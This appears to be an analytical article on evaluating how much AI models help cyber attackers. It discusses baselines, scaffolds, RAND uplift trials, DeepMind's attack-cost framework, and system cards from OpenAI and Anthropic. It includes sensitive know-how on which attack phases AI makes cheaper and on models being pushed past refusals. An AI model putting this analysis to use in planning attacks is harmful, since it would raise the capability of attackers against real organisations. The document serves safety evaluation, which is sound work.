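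Evaluators should interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy cautiously. According to Thesis9, AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A state team could supply all three, and its own hackers could step in when the agent got stuck, so the failure doesn't show that the model is safe in that attacker's hands. In a fairer test, engineers would have several weeks to build a scaffold on practice networks, a professional would guide the agent during the run, and defenders on the range could shut the attack down.

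## Comparing with what the attacker achieves without the model

A well-matched set-up measures what an attacker can do with the model. Uplift is that result minus the baseline, which is what the same attacker can do without the model, and many evaluations never measure the baseline. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker. A professional team might have broken into the same network in two weeks without any AI, or might have failed. The model would add far less if the team could have succeeded without it, although its score would be the same.

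Research papers often lack this comparison too. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of AI agents for security work, finds that about 12 per cent of the papers it covers compare agents with people and 36 per cent compare them with non-AI tools. Many compare one agent with another, which can show which scaffold is better but not what an attacker gains from using either.

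### Why a state team can gain less from a better agent

In the first section's example, the model raised the novice's score from 5 to 35 per cent and the state team's from 70 to 80. The state team gained a third as much despite having a much better scaffold, because its agent mostly solved tasks that the team could already do. Let *M* be the share of tasks the agent solves by itself, and *O* the share that both the agent and the unaided attacker can solve. If the attacker ends up completing every task that either of them can do, then

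A(*a*) = B(*a*) + *M* − *O*, so uplift = *M* − *O*.

The novice's plain agent might solve 33 in every 100 tasks, 3 of which the novice could have solved alone, so the gain is 30 percentage points. The state team's agent might solve 75 in every 100, but the team could already solve 65 of those, so it gains only 10 points.

This pattern depends on the difficulty of the tasks. On a much harder set, the state team might solve 10 per cent of the tasks unaided and its agent 45 per cent. If both solve the same 8 per cent, the agent adds 37 points. A novice whose plain agent solves 4 per cent of the same tasks can gain 4 points at most. A claim that AI helps novices more than experts therefore needs to specify the tasks.

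The formula also leaves out how well people work with the agent. An expert and an agent together may solve tasks that neither could solve alone, and a novice may fail at a task that a more skilled person would have completed with the same agent.

Success rates can also hide a large gain in speed. Suppose a team has 10,000 working hours a year, and each operation takes 100 hours and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The team completes 70 successful operations a year. If the model cuts the time to 40 hours and raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the team completes 200, almost three times as many, though the uplift in success rate is only 10 points.

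### Choosing and measuring a baseline

The evaluator first has to decide what "without the model" means. Human uplift studies usually assign people at random to work with or without AI. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines them as studies that measure the effect of AI relative to a status quo. A few years ago, a hacker's status quo was a search engine and ordinary security tools. By late 2026 it also included other companies' models and free models that anyone could run.

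Suppose a novice scores 5 per cent with no AI, 25 per cent with a free model, and 35 per cent with the model under test. The tested model adds 30 points over no AI but only 10 over the free model. A company deciding whether to release the tested model should care mainly about the 10 points, while an agency studying how AI has changed hacking needs the 30-point figure. Either figure can be correct as long as the evaluator states the baseline.

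The best way to measure a baseline for novice attackers is with a control group. The evaluator recruits people who fit the attacker's profile, assigns half at random to use the model, and gives everyone the same tasks, time and ordinary tools. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at hacking than people who don't. Such trials are slow, and models change quickly. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and documented some emerging remedies, including standard libraries of tasks and test software with tracked versions.

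For professionals, it is often cheaper to time experts on each task, or estimate how long they would take, and then record which tasks a model can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the length of cyber tasks this way and says that the length models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI later reported a doubling every few months.

Estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on the token budget as well as the model. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to estimate how long a hacking task a model can handle, measured by the time a human would need. Increasing the budget from two million tokens to ten million raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

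Expert times still need converting into uplift, because a professional has to set up the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes an expert *H* hours by hand. The expert spends *s* hours on an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, and does the job by hand if it fails. Then

expected hours saved = *pH* − *s*.

On The Last Ones, *H* is about 14 hours, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had a *p* of 0.6. If setting up and checking an attempt took two hours, the expert would save 0.6 × 14 − 2 = 6.4 hours on average. The expert would save no time if the agent succeeded less than one time in seven.

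This baseline doesn't work for novices. A task that takes an expert 14 hours might take a novice a month, or the novice might never finish it. For large organised teams, a third method is to estimate the cost of each part of an attack, because using a control group or timing people can't measure an operation involving dozens of people.

### What 157 people achieved with 2025 chatbots

RAND used a control group in the trial that AISI commissioned, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In it, 157 participants at different skill levels attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

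The main measure was whether participants could complete any of three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a whole attack. RAND found that the uplift was generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain the differences. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

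An insignificant result is not the same as no effect, and a rough calculation shows how much a trial of this size leaves open. If the participants divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, there would be about 40 people in each of four groups. Suppose 20 per cent of the novices without AI completed the easiest chain and 38 per cent of those with AI did. The standard error of the difference would be

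√(0.20 × 0.80/40 + 0.38 × 0.62/40) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points.

On these assumptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points, so the data would fit both a useless model and one that nearly tripled the novices' completion rate. A trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates. With groups of 40, the 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. RAND rightly describes its evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

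The two harder chains were of little use for comparing the groups, since nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. When scores are close to zero both with and without the model, the result could mean that the model gave no help or that it helped people complete most of the attack. Evaluators can reduce this problem by scoring each stage of an attack as well as the final result.

RAND's participants answered questions along the way, and novices gained most on the first ones. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Even if few of these people could finish an attack, getting more of them started could increase the number of attackers. An evaluator who estimates total harm should therefore include people who would have given up at the beginning without the model.

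Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not significant. If AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the ratios could understate how much faster AI would make the same person.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 per cent of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore represents ordinary customers better than attackers who have a model without safeguards.

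### Claude Code on the same challenges

Less than a month after publishing the trial, RAND reported very different results on the same challenges. Its researchers ran Claude Code with Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened minimally, to get past unresponsive processes.

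RAND concluded that offensive abilities beyond most people's reach in 2025 were now available to anyone who could install Claude Code. If that is right, a novice's uplift over working without AI has risen from almost nothing to almost 100 points on the harder chains. But the retest doesn't measure that uplift directly, because the model, the scaffold and the person using them all changed at once.

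| | Chat assistant | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | Trial: novices and technical participants | Not compared |
| 2026 model | Not compared | Retest: RAND's researchers |

The scaffold may have mattered a great deal. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a set of tests from a cloud security company, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 59.3 per cent in one scaffold (also called a harness), Claude Code, and 42 per cent in another, ADK React. Both scaffolds are agents, so the comparison may be little guide to the size of the gap between an agent and a chatbot.

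*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* gives better evidence on chatbots. It analysed 2,299 chat messages from a live 24-hour university CTF in which 41 participants could use an AI assistant. Poor prompts and missing context often limited participants more than the model's reasoning did. Autonomous agents, which direct themselves, avoided this problem. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32.

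The new models probably mattered a great deal too, since weak models in that contest did badly in every scaffold. The most likely explanation for RAND's two results is that both a good model and an agent that could use it were necessary. In that case, no one can divide the improvement neatly between them.

The answer affects how to interpret the original trial. If Opus 4.1 could have solved the harder chains in Claude Code in 2025, the trial under-elicited the model, because a novice could have installed that agent at the time. If Opus 4.1 would have failed there too, the trial was a fair estimate of what novices could do with the model. An evaluator could test this by running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on the same challenges, if Anthropic still offers it. The test would need no human participants and might cost only tens of dollars.

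The change of person is harder to correct for. Researchers who have just run a trial on a set of challenges know that each one can be solved and roughly how long it should take. They can also tell when a program has frozen, whereas a novice might wait for hours or stop a scan that was working.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that such knowledge can matter even when an agent carries out most of the task. In the about 400,000 Claude Code sessions it analyses, Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude.

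A CTF supplies the target and the goal, which removes many of the decisions an attacker would otherwise make. This makes it more plausible that a real novice could have repeated RAND's retest. It also makes the retest a poorer guide to a real attack, in which the novice would have to choose a victim and decide what to do after getting in.

The most useful next step would be a small trial in which novices attempt the same challenges with Claude Code. An effect this large can be detected with few people. If all 20 novices in a trial completed a chain that almost nobody had completed before, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate among similar people was at least 86 per cent. A control group of similar size would show whether novices without AI still fail.

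### Can a novice use what a novice could not build?

Claude Code is easier to install than a dedicated hacking framework, which may have its own settings and faults. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) examines how a beginner coped with such a framework. The beginner was Schachner, a computer science undergraduate who had never taken part in a CTF. She used Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a free framework that connects language models to ordinary security tools, and ran it mostly with two older Claude models.

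Schachner practised on another competition, then attempted five tasks from Austria's national cybersecurity challenge. The study compared her with 29 people who had tried that challenge and answered a survey, but far fewer of them answered the questions about individual tasks.

| Task and difficulty | Survey average, hours | Beginner with CAI, hours | Survey average, attempts | Beginner with CAI, attempts |
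|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 1.8 | 7 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Nokia (easy) | 2.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 5 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 3.3 | 10, unsolved | 2.3 | 20 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 7.7 | 4 | 5.0 | 10 |

She solved four of the five, including the one the organisers rated hardest. So at least one person with no hacking experience could get real use out of a framework she had not built. But the framework was far from automatic. On CorpoFeed, it could not use a debugger correctly, so she had to work out part of the solution by hand. That task took her seven hours, although it was meant for beginners.

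She was also an unusual beginner, with about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems and a co-author who already knew the framework and its developers. A teenager who has never used a command line might have stopped at CorpoFeed, or at the installation. A reference attacker's profile should therefore describe her as having little security skill but considerable related technical skill.

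The survey doesn't supply her baseline either, because it describes what other people did. Her baseline would be her own performance on similar tasks without CAI, or that of similar beginners without it. The respondents reported their own times, and only four gave a solve rate for each of the last two tasks. Some may have used AI, since only 31 per cent said they had no experience of using it in their work.

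The study shows that such use is possible, but not how common it is or how much the framework added. Its results may already understate what people like Schachner can do, since newer models would probably avoid some of the faults she had to work around. Fadilpašić reports another single case that supports the same conclusion, in which a beginner breached 14 companies with off-the-shelf agents.

Novices don't gain most in every larger comparison. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day CTF in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with AI were much more productive than those without it, but the results for less-skilled teams were weaker.

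The teams in that contest were not randomly assigned to use AI, and weaker teams may have wanted it most. The figures come from Hack The Box, which ran the contest and has a commercial interest in security training. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* describes the AI teams as having humans in the loop. Their involvement may explain much of the disagreement, because an expert who directs an agent can contribute knowledge that a novice lacks.

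The university contest suggests the same explanation. Experts there wrote more technically detailed prompts, while people with less expertise tended to repeat similar prompts, hoping for a better answer. Yet some participants with little CTF knowledge but plenty of AI experience achieved competitive scores. This supports recording participants' AI skill separately from their security skill when recruiting "novices".

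On current evidence, novices probably gain most when the agent works towards a clearly defined goal on its own, while experts may gain more when a task needs repeated human direction. An evaluator can check this by giving both groups the same agent, first letting them intervene and then not.

### Which expensive steps does the model make cheaper?

No evaluator can randomly assign spies to work with or without a model. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, offer a way to study skilled attackers without observing them. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, asks which parts of an attack are expensive without AI and then tests whether a model could make those parts cheaper. It has four stages:

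1. Choose a set of attacks that represents what happens in the real world. The DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven general types.
2. Divide each attack into phases and estimate what each would cost without AI. The costliest phases are the bottlenecks.
3. Give the model tasks that require the skills used in those bottlenecks.
4. Compare its time, reliability and need for human expertise with the baseline, and estimate how much cheaper the whole attack becomes.

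For the second stage, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 well-known attacks, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI tools. They estimated the days of labour and other expenses for each phase, and Rodriguez and colleagues converted the labour into dollars using a salary of $500,000. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

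| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or causes damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to run the attack | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the software to the target | 4 | 8% |
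| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised computers | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence | 2 | 3% |

An evaluator can use these shares to estimate the effect of a model. If phase *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the cost and the model cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *r*ᵢ, then

share of total cost saved = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*₇*r*₇.

Halving the cost of weaponisation would save about 18 per cent of the total, while making installation free would save only 3 per cent. By the same formula, even if weaponisation became free and nothing else changed, the attack would still cost 64 per cent of what it does now, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making reconnaissance free as well would raise that to about 2.2 times.

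For a state team, the big advantage of this approach is that it can measure how much of the specialists' time the model would free for other targets. This matters more than whether the team could complete an attack without AI, since it probably could. A CTF score can't measure the time saved, because the tasks that raise the score may have little to do with the work that takes up most of the specialists' time.

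The DeepMind team's own test, for example, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private challenges with a limit of 30 commands each. The model solved 11. It did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, succeeding on 40 per cent of those challenges and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an early model by late 2026 standards and a current one would do much better, so the overall score is out of date, but the pattern shows why the phases matter. Rodriguez and colleagues link avoiding detection mainly to installation and to command and control, which together make up only about a tenth of the average cost.

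Help with those phases can still matter a lot. As the earlier example of a persistent spy showed, stealth can decide whether an attack on a single target succeeds, and a cost estimate doesn't capture this.

The estimates have other weaknesses. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done in each phase, so they may have left out the cost of failed ideas, which could make the search for unknown flaws look cheaper than it is. One or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and all of them worked for the same company. A single attack can also dominate an average. The mean cost of actions on objectives was $525,000 with the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and $16,500 without it.

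If labour accounts for most of the cost of every phase, paying everyone a tenth of the high salary would leave each phase's share of the total almost unchanged. What the attacker already owns matters more than the salary. An intelligence service with a stock of unused software flaws may spend little on weaponisation for its next operation, so a model that finds flaws would save it less than we would estimate from the average. Rodriguez and colleagues also asked for the minimum resources a sophisticated attacker might need, which is probably a better starting point for such a service.

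Spreading a cost over many victims has a similar effect. Malicious software that costs $200,000 to prepare adds $200,000 to the cost of attacking one ministry but only $200 per victim in an attack on 1,000 companies. In the second case, the gang would save more from a model that cut the work repeated for every victim.

Cheaper attacks can also put new victims at risk. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations rely on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that experts are too few and too busy to bother with them. An attack is worth making if

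chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack.

A criminal who spends $100,000 on an attack with a 20 per cent chance of success needs a target worth more than $500,000 to expect a profit. If a model halved the cost of weaponisation and reconnaissance, the total would fall to about $72,000 and the threshold to about $362,000. A company worth $400,000 to the criminal would then become a target, even though the criminal could already have carried out the attack without the model. Irregular criticises evaluations that reward only full autonomy, because a model can change the economics of an attack by speeding up a few difficult steps under human direction.

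Someone still has to measure how much faster those steps become. An evaluator can give security professionals pairs of similar tasks from the main bottlenecks and have them do one with the model and one without, varying which comes first. Recording hours as well as successes would show gains even if everyone finished every task. These professionals are reasonable stand-ins for a criminal group at RAND's OC3 level, and perhaps for part of a state team at OC4. They are poor stand-ins for OC5 teams, because outsiders don't know what tools those teams already have or how long their work takes without AI.

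## Working an example and writing the attacker statement

This example uses invented figures. A company is about to sell access to a new model and wants to know who would become more dangerous with it. Its evaluator runs the model on 40 hacking tasks in three set-ups with the same token budget. The model refuses none of them. Novices and professional hackers then attempt the same tasks without the model. No intelligence service will take part, so the evaluator asks former government hackers to estimate what a state team would solve.

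| | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Model in an off-the-shelf agent | 12 |
| Model in a public offensive framework | 20 |
| Model in a scaffold that took six engineer-weeks ($24,000) | 28 |
| Novice without the model | 2 |
| Criminal team without the model | 14 |
| State team without the model | 26 |

The company will probably want to publish the highest score, 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent.

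### Attainable score, uplift and hidden help

The novice is one person who has no security training and works with an ordinary account, $500 and two weeks. The criminal team has ten professionals and $1 million, like RAND's OC3, and the state team has 100 people and $10 million, like OC4. Both teams could pay for the six-week scaffold. The novice can buy the off-the-shelf agent but might not be able to get the public framework working, so the table covers both possibilities.

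| Tasks, out of 40 | Novice without the framework | Novice with the framework | Criminal team | State team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, P | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Best score with the model, A(*a*) | 12 | 20 | 28 | At least 28 |
| Baseline, B(*a*) | 2 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Uplift | 10 | 18 | 14 | At least 2 |
| Hidden help | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the novice's baseline from the published score would give an uplift of 26 tasks, well above the true figure of 10 or 18.

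The criminal team's uplift of 14 assumes that the agent works alone. If the team also does by hand whatever the agent fails at, its uplift is the number of tasks that only the agent can solve. The agent solved 28 tasks and the team 14, so both solved between 2 and 14 of the same tasks, and the uplift is between 14 and 26. An evaluator who recorded which tasks each solved could replace that range with a single figure.

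### Does the novice have the framework?

Suppose the company decided in advance to require identity checks if the model let a novice solve at least 12 more tasks. The novice gains only 10 without the framework, so the company sells the model to anyone, but gains 18 with it, so the company checks its customers. The framework also changes who benefits most, because the criminal team gains 14, which is more than the novice gains without the framework but less than the novice gains with it.

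To settle this, the evaluator has to find out more about novices rather than run more tests of the model, because the model's scores are the same either way. Novices can easily get a copy of the framework, which is free and public, but they may struggle to run it. A simple check would be to give it to ten people who fit the novice's profile, with no help, and see how many have it working after two weeks.

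If six of the ten succeed, the average novice's best score is

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 tasks,

which is an average uplift of 14.8. The company should still give more weight to the 18, because the four people who gave up do nothing to reduce the harm that the other six could cause. Ten people is also a very small sample. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent.

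### Paying for the six-week scaffold

The six-week scaffold would cost $24,000, which is 48 times the novice's budget but only 2.4 per cent of the criminal team's. If the team uses it against 100 companies, the cost is $240 per company, but a team with one target has to justify the full amount.

Whether the extra performance is worth $24,000 depends partly on how many targets the attacker has. The scaffold solved 28 tasks and the free framework solved 20, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the same difference applied to real companies, the scaffold would give a gang with 100 targets 20 more break-ins, at $1,200 each. For a gang with one target, an extra break-in would cost $24,000 / 0.2 = $120,000, and many gangs would sensibly use the free framework instead. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend including economic measures in evaluations for reasons like this. They argue that attackers adopt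 an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more people, is easy to use, or helps them avoid detection, and a benchmark score doesn't measure most of these.

The $240 figure holds only if the same scaffold works on all 100 companies without much adaptation and somebody pays the $24,000 before the first attack. The novice can't pay that sum upfront, however many targets are available.

But a developer could pay for it and sell copies. Charging 100 customers $240 each would recover the whole cost, and the novice could buy a copy with less than half of the $500. The novice's best score would then be 28, the uplift 26, and the hidden help zero. A paid edition of ARTEX was already available in late 2026, so evaluators should check for commercial scaffolds as well as free ones.

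### Why the state team's uplift is a minimum

The state team could have built the evaluator's scaffold, so its best score shouldn't be below 28. The team could also have kept improving the scaffold. The evaluator stopped after six engineer-weeks, and nobody knows what the model would have scored after sixty.

The team can also combine the agent's work with its own. The agent solved 28 of the 40 tasks and the team solved 26, so they solved at least 14 of the same tasks. The uplift from this scaffold is therefore between 2 and 14 tasks.

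The state team had only 14 tasks left to solve, so no scaffold could have raised its gain above 14. These tasks therefore can't show whether a scaffold would help the team on harder targets or make it faster. The 2 tasks in the table show only that the test was too easy to settle the question.

### How much could be luck?

With only 40 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can change a score noticeably. A standard way to express this is the Wilson 95 per cent interval. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

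[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| | Share solved | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week scaffold, 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Public framework, 20 of 40 | 50% | 35–65% |
| Off-the-shelf agent, 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Novice without the model, 2 of 40 | 5% | 1–17% |

The novice's uplift is probably real in either case. If the scores are independent, the 25-point gain with the off-the-shelf agent has an interval of about 9 to 41. The state team's minimum gain of 5 points has an interval of about −15 to 25, so the data don't show that the scaffold alone outperforms the team. The true uncertainty is larger because the team's baseline is only an estimate.

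The intervals for the framework and the off-the-shelf agent overlap, but one may still be better than the other. Both attempted the same 40 tasks, so the evaluator can compare them on the tasks that only one of them solved. If the framework solved everything the off-the-shelf agent did and 8 more, the result is unlikely to be luck, because two equally good set-ups would produce such a one-sided split less than 1 per cent of the time (2 × ½⁸). If the framework solved 16 tasks that the off-the-shelf agent failed, but failed 8 that the agent solved, the net gain would still be 8, but equally good set-ups would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time. Publishing results for each task lets readers check this themselves.

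An interval also doesn't account for mistaken assumptions about the attacker. Assuming that the novice can use the framework changes the novice's score by 20 points, more than the margin of error on either side of any score in the table. Readers who see "70 per cent, interval 55 to 82" may think the true figure for a novice lies in that range, but the best estimates for a novice are 30 and 50 per cent, depending on that assumption.

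### The statement

The evaluator can now write a statement to publish beside the score. This one is for the novice:

> This test represents a novice working alone, with no security training, an ordinary account, $500 and two weeks. A novice can buy the off-the-shelf agent and download the public framework. With the framework, the model solved 20 of 40 tasks (95% interval: 35–65%). Novices without the model solved 2, using ordinary security tools. Our engineers also spent six weeks on a scaffold with which the model solved 28. A novice could not build or buy that scaffold, so the 8 extra solves depended on help a novice would not have. Even 20 is probably too high for a typical novice, because our staff installed and ran the framework. We will review this statement by 5 March 2027, or earlier if the model changes or somebody publishes a better scaffold.

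The sentence about likely error is the easiest to leave out, but readers need it to know how to adjust the score. It should give one direction for the error and a reason, because a caveat like "results may vary" is true of any test. In this example, the evaluator's staff are better at running software than most novices, so the error probably makes the score too high.

A statement for the state team would need the opposite warning, that 28 is likely to be too low, because the team could build the six-week scaffold and its engineers could probably improve on it. The criminal team's version would give the team's budget and say that the team could have built everything the evaluator supplied. Publishing all three statements would add fewer than 400 words to a company document that may already exceed 200 pages.

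### Choosing the review date

The review date in the example is three months after the test. A year would be too long at the recent rate of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task frontier models could handle had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of

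2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.6

in three months, and nearly sixfold in a year. By May, two newer models had significantly outperformed even this trend.

As other models improve, the tested model's uplift over the alternatives shrinks, even if its own ability stays the same. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap persists, a novice may be able to get similar help from a free model about seven months after the company's launch. The gap may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not tune the open models for its tests.

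A company may also update a model without changing its name. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version. That difference alone could be luck, but only the newer version completed Cooling Tower. AISI also warned that later versions of a model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. The statement should therefore identify the exact version that the evaluator tested.

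New models can arrive just as quickly. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. About ten weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for their successors in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The evaluator can review the statement without repeating the whole test. This involves looking for new public or commercial scaffolds, running the best one on the same tasks, and checking whether the novice's ordinary tools now include a better free model. If nothing has changed, the evaluator only needs to update the statement's date.

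### A well-funded attacker with a simple scaffold

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in August 2025, provide one of the clearest attacker profiles in published evaluations. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could collect data for training the model to do harm, but could not create a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

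The profile covers money, AI skill and access to the model. It leaves out how many people the attacker has, how long they can work, what kind of target they want and whether they mind being noticed. The attacker's seven-figure computing budget alone meets or exceeds RAND's OC3 limit of $1 million.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further on 264 CTFs, giving it a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional-level CTFs rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of OpenAI's o3. On five cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints. The team also tried training on another model's successful runs and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

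The training was probably better than the imagined attacker's, because OpenAI used its own most effective methods, which an outsider with the same money might not have. But the scaffold was probably worse. It consisted of basic tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds with sub-agents have improved results elsewhere. A better scaffold might have reduced many of the model's failures, such as waiting too long for slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. An attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could easily have afforded a $24,000 scaffold.

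Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the ranges and most of the CTFs, but they did not measure a human baseline for hacking. They compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with that of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be well below High capability. That comparison was reasonable for deciding whether gpt-oss had reached the threshold, but it doesn't show whether releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do with other open models.

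OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in cybersecurity. That conclusion was probably right, because the model could not complete even the easiest ranges without hints, but it would have been easier to defend if the team had also spent a few weeks working on the scaffold.

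Wallace and colleagues account for novices well in a footnote about their biology tests. They say that building some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so the results help to estimate an "upper bound" on what a novice would gain. Readers can then see what the evaluators supplied that the attacker could not, and which way it biased the result.

Another footnote shows why a report should explain its intervals. The study reports 95 per cent intervals but describes taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of its resampled results, a range that covers 90 per cent of them. It resampled the attempts at each task but not the tasks, so the range also does not account for chance in the choice of tasks.

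### OpenAI and Irregular on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does nearly the reverse. Its cyber section names no attacker, but it describes the most important test in useful detail. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's off-the-shelf agent, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It received a goal, the target's source code and common research tools.

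OpenAI's experts supervised the runs but could not give the model ideas or influence the direction of its research. The scores therefore reflect little help from the experts, although OpenAI calls the assessments "expert-led". Someone with no security training could have written a similar goal and started the same agent if they had the source code and an account that allowed this kind of work.

The experts did make one contribution that a novice might not have. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. A novice might have thought the job was finished after 29 hours, or discovered the problem only when the attack failed on a real victim.

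OpenAI does not give the cost of these runs or the number of attempts. Without the cost, readers can't tell whether 64 sub-agents working for up to 41 hours would fit a novice's budget or only a gang's. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how long a human expert would have taken, so the test is strong evidence of what Astra can do but not of its uplift for professionals. The biology section of the same card does have human baselines. For one test, 12 scientists with doctorates answered the same questions as the models.

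Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside evaluation of the same model. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The intervals for those scores are about 32 to 45 per cent and 11 to 20 per cent, so Astra's improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Irregular also says that the browser in one of Astra's successful attacks had a major protection turned off, so the attack alone would not have taken over an ordinary browser.

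The two evaluations' results for well-protected targets appear to conflict. OpenAI found that Astra could break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two organisations may define "hardened" differently, or Irregular's set-up may have been weaker. Irregular does not describe its scaffold or token budget, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. A state team could use at least as many sub-agents as OpenAI did and run them for longer, so a security team may be wrong to find Irregular's result reassuring.

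### Anthropic's division by access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1.

The tiers don't specify who the people are, although professionals could probably direct a Tier 1 model much better than a novice could.

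Anthropic is clearer about access. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos is for vetted users, and Anthropic tested it with all safeguards off. On most interfaces, when Fable's safeguards flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable provides no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, and reports no separate cyber scores for it. Opus 4.8 is a proper baseline for a novice with an ordinary account, but not for anyone who gets past the safeguards, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible.

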